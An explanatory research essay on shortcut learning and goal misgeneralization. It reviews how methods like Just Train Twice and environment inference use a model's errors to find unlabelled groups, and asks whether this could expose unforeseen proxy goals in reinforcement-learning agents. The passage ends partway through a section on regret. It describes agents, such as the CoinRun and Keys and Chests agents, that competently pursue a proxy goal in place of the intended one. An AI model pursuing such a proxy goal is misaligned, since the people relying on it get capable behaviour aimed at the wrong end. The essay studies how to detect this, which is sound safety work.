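# Inferring hidden groups from a model's errors as a way to find unforeseen proxy goals in AI systems

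## Shortcuts, hidden groups and proxy goals

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to rely on features that predict the right answer in its training data but that its designers never meant it to use. Researchers often study it with Waterbirds, a set of pictures that a model must sort into waterbirds, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, and landbirds, which here means every other species. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the pictures by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a rule that used only the background would be right 95% of the time.

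The bird is the intended feature, the one the designers meant the model to use, also called the core or invariant feature. The background is the shortcut, or spurious feature. Each picture has an outcome label, which is the recorded correct answer, and the combinations of label and background form four groups. Minority groups are those in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer, and they are usually small. Here they are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Waterbirds on land are the smallest group, with 56 of the 4,795 pictures.

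Rare cases carry little weight in ordinary training, which goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). The procedure looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its outcome label, and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets worse. All $n$ pictures count equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land supply about 1% of the terms. Average accuracy on test pictures hides the same cases for the same reason. Researchers therefore also measure worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. For a classifier $f_\theta$ and groups $g$ this is

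$$\min_{g}\; P\big(f_\theta(x)=y \mid g\big).$$

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a Waterbirds model in the ordinary way and got 97.3% average accuracy and 72.6% worst-group accuracy. The model's accuracy on each of the four groups explains how both figures can be true. The shares in the table follow from the 95:5 split and the 23% of training pictures that show waterbirds.

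| Group | Share of training pictures | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 73% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 22% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | about 4% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | about 1% | 72.6% |

In the test set, half the pictures of each type of bird show it on land and half on water, but researchers usually compute average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Weighting the four figures that way gives the 97.3%. The minority groups together make up about 5% of the weight, so a model can misclassify more than a quarter of their pictures and lose only about 1.3 points of average accuracy.

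The gap between average and worst-group accuracy depends a good deal on how the model is trained. Liu and colleagues tuned their model for worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, so their figure of 72.6% is comparatively high. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model until it classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land backgrounds, but its test accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. Its average was again 97.3%. When they stopped after a single pass through the data, the average was 93.8% and the worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. An engineer who saw only the averages would have found nothing alarming in any of these runs.

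Waterbirds is an artificial case, but similar shortcuts have turned up in data that nobody designed to contain them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects several from the medical literature. One skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler. A pneumonia detector was more likely to report pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals whose patients were in worse health. Shah and colleagues suggest describing these errors in terms of goals. For example, the designers of the skin-lesion classifier wanted it to detect tumours, but its behaviour fits the goal of detecting rulers.

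### The CoinRun experiment

The word "goal" applies only loosely to an image classifier. It fits better in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and training adjusts it towards behaviour that earns more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed how a learned shortcut can guide such an agent through a whole sequence of actions.

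They used CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the episode. The researchers normally trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random accessible spot, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

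An agent that ignores coins will sometimes run into one by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen if the agent couldn't see the coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts, so it may have responded to the coin a little. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost identical rewards whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that their agent collected coins only by luck. The results differ on whether the agent kept any trace of the intended goal, but both agents went to the same place.

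Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents, each with the coin randomly placed in a larger share of its training levels than the last. They counted separately how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it missed the coin but still reached the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin on test levels, and larger shares improved it further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position instead of the share of levels. Agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level collected coins throughout the level at test time.

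A little variety in training does not always fix the problem. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner, then widened the region in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that the original CoinRun experiment tested no share of varied levels between zero and 2%. They built three small, similar grid worlds and tried shares from 0.001% to 10%. Under ordinary training, two of the worlds needed about 10% of such levels before agents pursued the right goal, and the third needed about 1%. The amount of variety needed therefore differs from task to task, and designers cannot predict it from these experiments.

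Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training can fail when only a small share of levels are proxy-distinguishing, meaning that the proxy goal and the intended goal require different behaviour. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is one example. Suppose that the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are proxy-distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, where the best behaviour for the proxy is also the best for the intended goal. Its average reward is therefore at most $\alpha$ below the best possible average. If training stops at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at this one. The theorem establishes only that this can happen, and how likely it is depends on what the learning algorithm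 tends to favour. The same arithmetic applies to Waterbirds, where 5% of the pictures hold most of the evidence against relying on the background but barely affect the average.

### Goal misgeneralization and loss of capability

The CoinRun agent learned a proxy goal, one that earned high reward in training because it usually led to the same behaviour as the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward from the intended one. They distinguish this from capability failures, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

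Shah and colleagues studied an agent that showed both failures. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training a partner bot often showed it the correct order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they swapped the partner for one that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it from sphere to sphere, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. It did far worse than a policy that moved at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate has a systematic bias, a better model of the world may make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong thing.

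Langosco and colleagues give the definition a formal version too. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what the agent did. They compute how probable $\tau$ would be if it came from something pursuing one of a set of reward functions $R$, and how probable it would be if it came from a "device", a fixed rule $d$ that maps observations to actions:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

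The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and, on average over its trajectories, $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$. The researchers checked this on a small grid. A policy that walked straight to the target's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that wandered at random whenever it left its memorized path had a probability of 0.07. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that a useful prior over objectives is hard to write down. Finding an unforeseen goal this way is also difficult because the first sum runs over a list of candidate goals, which on the grid was every accessible square, and a goal missing from the list contributes nothing.

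Shah and colleagues define the phenomenon for any learning system. Under their definition, the model's behaviour in the new setting, without tuning, fits some goal other than the intended one. The model must still be capable of the intended task there, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task. They do not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

A model can learn a proxy goal even when the reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the training objective itself fails to capture what people intend. The CoinRun agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin. This reward was correct on every training level, but because the coin was always at the end, it was also compatible with the goal of reaching the end.

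### Why an unanticipated proxy is harder

The most direct way to deal with a known shortcut is to label it in the training data. Sagawa and colleagues add a group label to every training picture and minimize the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, a method called group distributionally robust optimization. Liu and colleagues measured its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 91.4%, against 72.6% for ordinary training. Labels that only roughly identify the shortcut also help. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, blond hair is correlated with being female. Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender label and supplied five other attributes, of which only "wearing lipstick" was closely related to gender. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender label and 37.8% with ordinary training.

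Balancing the data also works, as the randomly placed coins show, and so does a targeted test, such as moving the coin and watching what happens. But each remedy requires knowing to check the background, gender or the coin's position. These remedies therefore don't work for an unanticipated proxy, which is a shortcut or proxy goal that nobody had named before looking for it. A person who does not suspect the background will not label backgrounds. A fresh test set from the same source does not help much either, because it has the same correlation. Liu and colleagues could calculate the 72.6% figure only because somebody had recorded the background behind each bird.

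More variety in general does not expose a proxy goal if the feature that separates it from the intended goal stays fixed. CoinRun was designed to force agents to generalize, and its levels varied enormously in layout, but the coin's position did not vary. Shah and colleagues say a core difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity before deployment, and they point to features of the world that stay fixed throughout training without anyone thinking of them as features. They imagine an assistant that learns to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic. Every request it sees fits both "book a restaurant" and "book what she prefers", so building a test that separates them would have required someone to think of a pandemic.

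Sometimes a proxy goal is hard to identify even after the failure has been observed. Langosco and colleagues saw their agent run past the coin but could not tell whether its goal was to move right or to reach the end wall. To find out, they made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so two components had learned different proxies. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, usually following colour rather than shape, although the training reward had been equally consistent with either.

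Researchers in both areas have noted that shortcuts resemble proxy goals. Langosco and colleagues describe both as competent behaviour that works in training and fails elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who assume no prior knowledge of the proxy, say that goal misgeneralization is similar to shortcut learning, except that the system learns a shortcut reward function. However, Langosco and colleagues observe that failures of capability and of goal are hard to disentangle in supervised learning. When a classifier mislabels a gull in a forest, it may be unclear whether it failed to recognize the gull or recognized it but based its label on the trees. The training data also differ. Waterbirds contains a few pictures in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, whereas the original CoinRun training levels contain no case in which running to the end misses the coin, and so have no minority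 group.

Researchers have found ways to handle shortcuts in classifiers without naming them in advance. They infer likely groups from a model's behaviour, for instance by collecting the training examples it gets wrong. Could this approach also help them find proxy goals that nobody has named?

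## How a model's errors expose groups nobody labelled

A Waterbirds model that relies on the background will misclassify many waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Its mistakes on the training pictures therefore give a rough list of examples from the minority groups. An engineer can make this list without suspecting the background, because it requires only the model's predictions and the outcome labels. Annotation-free group inference uses this idea to divide training examples into likely groups based on a model's behaviour, without group labels on those examples. The model used for this is called the reference model, and it usually comes from ordinary training.

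Later work builds on two versions of this idea, both from papers at the same 2021 conference. Liu and colleagues collected the reference model's errors directly. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, looked for the way of dividing the data that makes the reference model's features predict the label least consistently from group to group. Liu and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one, Learning from Failure (2020), which trains a deliberately biased model alongside the one engineers mean to use.

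### Just Train Twice

The method of Liu and colleagues, Just Train Twice (JTT), begins with a reference model $\hat f_{\text{id}}$ that trains in the ordinary way for $T$ steps and then stops. The engineer runs this model over the training data and collects every example on which its answer differs from the outcome label. These examples are the error set:

$$E=\{(x_i,y_i)\ \text{such that}\ \hat f_{\text{id}}(x_i)\neq y_i\}$$

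A new model then trains on the same data, but each example in the error set counts $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

$$J(\theta,E)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a factor of 1, this is ordinary training. On Waterbirds, the researchers used a factor of 100 and trained the reference model for 60 passes through the data.

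The stopping point matters because a large network can eventually memorize its training data. The model that Sagawa and colleagues trained to perfect training accuracy would have produced an empty error set. Liu and colleagues got high worst-group accuracy when they trained the reference model for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and lower accuracy with fewer or more. The error set also has to stay fixed for a while. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when they recomputed the set from the new model's errors every 10 passes and 88.6% when they did so every 50. They leave the reason as an open question.

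The JTT experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is negation words such as "never", which often appear in contradictions. In CivilComments, a model must sort online comments into toxic and non-toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Its last column divides JTT's gain over ordinary training by the gain from group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which uses group labels on the training data.

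| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

The mean of the last column is 75%, which is Liu and colleagues' main result. Across the four datasets, JTT's average accuracy was a mean of 4.2 points below the best on each. The CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks because, as Liu and colleagues note, balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO there. JTT also needs a small validation set with group labels to choose $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that without such labels, JTT improved on ordinary training only on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits.

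A recent rerun in Alavi's *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) was less favourable to JTT. Alavi compared several methods, using the same optimizer and training every model to the last pass. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 80.6% on Waterbirds and from 44.8% to 49.8% on CelebA, much smaller gains than in the original experiments. On UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two shortcuts, it raised accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2%. On the harder of two versions of Spawrious, a set in which location is the shortcut, JTT did worse than ordinary training, at 26.6% against 34.1%. This is a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped to design and run the experiments. The uniform protocol may also have put JTT at a disadvantage, because JTT depends heavily on tuning. Even so, the CelebA result is so far below the original 81.1% that the original figures look more like what JTT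 can reach with good tuning than what an engineer should expect.

### What the error set contains

The error set is more useful than the retrained model for finding an unanticipated proxy, because a person can read it. Liu and colleagues withheld the training data's group labels from JTT, then used them to check which examples it had collected. On Waterbirds, the worst group is waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training pictures. The error set included 87.5% of this group (its recall), and 19.1% of the error set came from the group (its precision).

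Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples and the same rates hold. The worst group then has 120 examples, and 105 of them are in the error set. Those 105 make up 19.1% of the error set, so the set has about 550 examples. An inspector reads 550 cases instead of 10,000, and about one in five comes from the worst group, compared with about one in 83 in a random sample. The last column below shows the same calculation for the other datasets.

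| Dataset | Worst group's share of the data | Recall | Precision | Error set per 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | about 550 |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | about 910 |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | about 3,050 |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | about 1,120 |

Manual inspection would work poorly on MultiNLI, because an inspector would have to read nearly a third of the data and only about one in 45 of the examples they read would come from the worst group.

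Precision for the worst group does not count landbirds on water, whose background is also misleading. Liu and colleagues computed each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. Multiplying the enrichment by the training share gives the approximate make-up of the 550 cases in the error set.

| Group | Enrichment | Cases among the 550 |
|---|---|---|
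| Waterbirds on land | 15.92 | about 105 |
| Landbirds on water | 6.97 | about 147 |
| Waterbirds on water | 2.40 | about 291 |
| Landbirds on land | 0.02 | about 8 |

Nearly half of the errors come from the two minority groups, which make up 5% of the data. But more than half are waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label, since only 23% of the training pictures show waterbirds. A model trained briefly on such data tends to predict "landbird" when the evidence is weak. They found the same pattern on CelebA, where blond women are heavily overrepresented in the error set even though the gender shortcut works for them.

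Of the 550 pictures in the error set, 72% show waterbirds, so an inspector who skimmed them might conclude only that the model is bad at waterbirds. Comparing pictures with the same outcome label reveals a pattern in the backgrounds. About 95% of the landbirds in the error set are on water, compared with 5% of all landbirds in the training data. About 27% of the waterbirds in the error set are on land, again compared with 5% in the training data. This comparison needs no group labels, but the inspector still has to think to check the background.

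Liu and colleagues also tested whether the particular pictures in the error set mattered. They replaced each one with a random picture from the same group and retrained, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The test is not very informative about waterbirds on land, because 49 of the 56 were already in the set and a random draw returns mostly the same pictures. It is more informative for the larger groups, where the mix of groups seems to matter much more than which pictures JTT selected.

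When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. They take this as evidence that these pictures help by correcting for the rare label. But accuracy may have fallen for another reason. If the upweighting factor stays at 100 and these pictures count only once, about 87% of the water backgrounds in the reweighted data belong to landbirds, so water becomes a shortcut for predicting landbirds instead of waterbirds. Liu and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a related test, in which they kept a factor they had tuned for the full error set.

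The rare label also accounts for part of JTT's success. Using the true group labels to upweight every minority picture by the same factor gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.7% for JTT. A good score after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the error set has isolated a shortcut.

In the CivilComments error set, toxic comments that mention a demographic group are about 8.5 times as common as in the training data, and the figure is almost the same for all eight identities the researchers tracked. The shortcut misleads the model on non-toxic comments that mention one of these identities, but those comments appear in the error set at less than a tenth of their rate in the training data. Someone reading the error set would learn that the model misses toxic comments but would see little sign of the shortcut.

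Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out how common minority examples should be among a model's errors. Suppose there are two labels, the shortcut agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the examples, and the model's answer matches the shortcut except in a share $\epsilon$ of cases. The model is then wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of the majority examples and $1-\epsilon$ of the minority examples, so

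$$P(\text{minority}\mid\text{error})=\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, this gives 72%. The share in JTT's Waterbirds error set is about 46%, by the arithmetic above. The formula assumes that the model makes errors at the same rate in both majority groups, but JTT's reference model misclassified about 13% of waterbirds on water and almost no landbirds on land. The result also depends on the model following the shortcut, which a later section examines.

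Garg and colleagues built a classifier around the same signal. After a first round of training, it sends the examples of each class that the model got right to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" branch, then trains separate outputs for the branches. The hard branches received 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% without any group labels, even for validation. JTT, which used group labels for validation, reached a similar 86.7%.

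A hard branch can still contain mostly ordinary pictures. The easy branch kept 92.3% of the pictures of landbirds on land, so up to 7.7% went elsewhere. At the training data's proportions, that is up to 560 of every 10,000 pictures, while the hard branch would catch only about 315 pictures of landbirds on water. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this problem for datasets with severe class imbalance.

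### Environment Inference for Invariant Learning

JTT treats every error alike. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), the method of Creager and colleagues, looks for something more specific, a division of the data under which the model's features change their meaning. They call the parts of such a division environments, a word they use interchangeably with "groups". Let $\Phi(x)$ be the model's internal representation of an example. The representation is invariant if any given value $h$ of it goes with the same average label in both environments:

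$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,e_2]\quad\text{for all }h$$

A Waterbirds model might have a representation that records only the background. About 85% of the training pictures with a water background show waterbirds. If an engineer divides the data at random, the figure is about 85% in both halves, so the representation looks invariant. If the engineer instead divides the data by whether the bird matches the background, the figure is 100% in one half and 0% in the other. A model trained to be invariant across this second division cannot rely on the background.

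Methods for invariant learning normally need someone to supply the environments. EIIL infers them in three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, typically in the ordinary way, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and adjust these probabilities until the division violates invariance as much as possible.
3. Freeze the division and train a new model from scratch with a method that seeks invariance, or good performance, across the inferred environments.

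The second step maximizes the following objective over the assignments $\mathbf q$, with the reference model held fixed:

$$C^{EI}(\tilde\Phi,\mathbf q)=\big\lVert\nabla_{\bar w}\tilde R^e(\bar w\circ\tilde\Phi,\mathbf q)\big\rVert,\qquad \tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi,\mathbf q)=\frac1N\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i)$$

$\tilde R^e$ is the model's loss, with each example weighted by how strongly it belongs to environment $e$. $\bar w$ is a multiplier on the model's output, fixed at 1, and the gradient measures how quickly the loss would change if the multiplier changed. A model that relies on the background would do better with more confident answers where background and bird match, and with less confident or reversed answers where they conflict. A large gradient therefore indicates that the shared classifier does not suit the environment.

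Creager and colleagues' Proposition 1 states when this recovers the right division. They take a binary label $y$, a binary shortcut $z$ and an intended feature $v$. If two environments differ in how often $y$ agrees with $z$, then a reference model that uses only $z$ and ignores $v$ violates invariance as much as possible. Conversely, if the representation uses only the shortcut, the division that violates invariance most is

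$$e_1=\{(v,z,y): y=z\},\qquad e_2=\{(v,z,y): y\neq z\}$$

On Waterbirds these would be the majority groups and the minority groups, found without background labels. The guarantee holds only if the reference model uses the shortcut alone. If the model also uses the intended feature, as on Waterbirds, the method may still find a useful division, but the proposition no longer applies. EIIL can fail outright when the intended feature predicts the training labels better than the shortcut does, because ordinary training then produces a reference model that uses the intended feature.

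EIIL and JTT can produce the same division. Creager and colleagues describe a simplified version of EIIL that sorts examples into bins by the reference model's output, then assigns examples in the same bin to different environments if their labels differ. If the model is very confident, almost all examples fall into two bins, and the division can amount to separating correct answers from errors. This happened on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO with true group labels.

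The clearest demonstration of EIIL uses coloured handwritten digits. The model must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that reads every digit correctly can score only 75%. Colour agrees with the label about 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 13.8% on the test. A method for invariant learning scored 65.5% with the environments supplied with the dataset and 68.4% with those that EIIL inferred. The inferred environments may work better because colour agrees with the label at similar rates in the supplied ones, 80% and 90%.

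On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues passed the inferred environments to group DRO. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, and average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. Most of the minority pictures ended up in the same environment. As with JTT, a partly trained reference model worked better. The researchers suspect this is because easy features such as background colour dominate early in training.

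Researchers still use EIIL as a component. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the environments EIIL inferred on coloured digits matched the true groups more than 95% of the time. Test accuracy varied a good deal with the training method applied to those environments. It was 58.5% with the invariant-learning method from the original EIIL paper, 68.2% with group DRO and 72.6% with the 2025 paper's own method. The last two figures have standard deviations of 7.0 and 5.5 points, so their order is uncertain.

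On other data, inferred groups are often a poorer substitute for true ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several correction methods using true group labels and labels inferred by the tool SpRAy. Scores were generally lower with the inferred labels, which the study attributes to labelling errors. Some validation sets also had only two examples per minority group, too few to choose reliably between models.

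### Finding a group and naming a shortcut

JTT returns a list of training examples and EIIL returns a probability for each one, but neither identifies a shortcut or what the examples have in common. Creager and colleagues needed existing background labels to tell that the minority groups had collected in one environment. They suggest that environment inference could help people discover where a model does badly, but leave this to future work.

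Retraining can work without naming the hidden group, since the second model needs only the example weights. To detect a proxy goal, however, somebody has to decide whether the property the errors share is a shortcut, a rare label or simply difficulty. For the skin-lesion classifier that relied on rulers, the error set would probably contain malignant lesions photographed without a ruler. Nothing in those pictures would look odd, and a dermatologist might well conclude that the lesions were hard to diagnose. The ruler would be easier to notice in benign lesions that the model had called malignant, or by comparing the missed malignant lesions with those it classified correctly.

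Some recent methods use other models for this interpretation. *CUBIC* (2025) uses models trained on both images and text to identify the concept behind a bias, either from a list of candidates or without one. On Waterbirds the list contains only water background and forest background, so whoever wrote it already suspected the background. Only the version without a list addresses proxies that nobody anticipated.

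Alavi describes a procedure that uses a classifier's mistakes to form hypotheses and then tests them. For each class, it compares examples that the classifier misclassifies or barely gets right with those it gets right most confidently. One model captions both sets, and a language model turns the consistent differences into hypotheses about the context, such as a type of background. The procedure then edits pictures to add or remove the suspected feature and measures how much the classifier's output changes compared with control edits. This last step checks whether the classifier responds to the feature, which a plausible hypothesis alone can't show.

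The procedure named the background on Waterbirds, both shortcuts on UrbanCars and gender on CelebA. Alavi scored the answers against a list of keywords fixed in advance. The answers matched on four of five datasets under a lenient reading and on two under a strict one, and the difference was mostly due to plurals. The editing test was less reliable at first, because it also confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as exchanging one background for another of the same type. The false confirmations disappeared when Alavi replaced the control edits, but this correction needs testing on new data because it was chosen after seeing the results.

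Naming a shortcut did not always lead to a repair. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 93.5% when the procedure used exact, ready-made edits, but 80.0% when it used edits from an image generator. Depending on the dataset, only 14% to 43% of the accepted generated edits changed the true background. On CelebA, one run discarded the direct gender edit during checking and kept "beard" along with an irrelevant hypothesis. Worst-group accuracy there was 42.8%, slightly below that of ordinary training.

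A model may also rely on several shortcuts, and its errors may reveal only the strongest at first. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds in which both the background and a watermark predicted the label. In one run, the watermark appeared among the hypotheses only after the procedure had dealt with the background. On UrbanCars, where the background and a second object are both shortcuts, JTT closed the accuracy gap due to the background but widened the gap due to the object to 16.4 points.

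## Applying the method to agents that pursue goals

A classifier gives one answer per picture, so an engineer can list its errors by comparing the answers with the labels. An agent may take hundreds of actions in an episode, and the reward measures how well the episode went but doesn't identify the goal the agent was pursuing. Using group inference on agents requires a counterpart for each part of the method. The table lists the closest counterparts and the main difficulty with each.

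| In a classifier | In an agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | Reward | It may not register a wrong choice that leaves the result unchanged |
| Group | A class of situations | The agent's own behaviour affects which situations it meets |
| Minority group | Proxy-distinguishing situations | Training may contain none |
| Error set | Episodes in which the agent earns less than it could | Incompetence also lowers reward |

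Researchers have worked out parts of this translation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize proxy-distinguishing situations and what it means for an agent to earn less than it could. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the group framework of Sagawa and colleagues to language models that use tools. The table as a whole is an inference from their work and from the research on classifiers.

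### Where the translation fits badly

Reward, like an outcome label, records success without identifying any shortcut, but it can be less detailed. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on Keys and Chests, a maze game in which the agent collects keys, uses one key to open each chest and earns reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half the keys.

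An agent that takes this detour can still open every chest, so its total reward may equal a perfect agent's. The detour lowers the agent's score only if later rewards count for less. With the discount factor of 0.999 per step that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use in their version of the game, a 50-step detour lowers the value of the next chest by about 5%. An engineer who added up rewards without discounting would leave the episode out of the error set.

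*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics, where each step can be checked on its own, and it does not show that they detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long episode. This is hard to detect from individual steps because each one can be competent. The key-collecting agent, for example, moves competently towards a useless key, and its only mistake is the choice of destination.

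Groups are also less stable for agents. A Waterbirds model sees the same 4,795 training pictures whatever it answers, but Langosco and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, updating the policy changes the training data. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin sees parts of the level it would have missed if it had touched the coin and ended the episode. A situation may also become proxy-distinguishing partway through an episode. In Keys and Chests, collecting keys serves both the proxy and the intended goal until the agent holds enough keys for the remaining chests. A single group label for the whole episode would miss this change.

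The minority group may be empty, as it was in the original CoinRun training levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training but not outside it. The paper proves that training under this condition may produce an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Such an agent could make no errors during training.

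An agent's errors may come from incompetence rather than a proxy goal. A CoinRun agent can miss the coin because it ran past it or because an enemy killed it first. The definition from Langosco and colleagues requires low test reward but sets no threshold, and it relies on a separate test of whether the agent is acting towards a goal, which reward alone cannot provide. Suppose an agent plays 10,000 levels, 100 of which are proxy-distinguishing, and follows the proxy in 90 of those. If it also fails through incompetence in 2% of the other levels, the error set contains 288 levels, and 31% of them involve the proxy. If it fails in 10% of the others, the share falls to 8%. A proxy goal should therefore be easier to find in the errors of a more capable agent, other things being equal.

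One agent may also pursue several proxies. The Keys and Chests agent sometimes became distracted by the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. An inspector reading the error set would have to separate these episodes from those in which the agent collected useless keys in the maze. The inspector also cannot use reward to distinguish proxies that earn the same amount. In CoinRun, moving right and going to the end wall both lead to a coin beside the wall, so Langosco and colleagues had to make the wall permeable to tell the two proxies apart.

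### Regret as an error signal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure how much less an agent earns than it could. They call each situation a level, $\theta$. The expected return $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ earns there on average under the intended goal $R$. The policy's regret is the best achievable return minus the return it achieves:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

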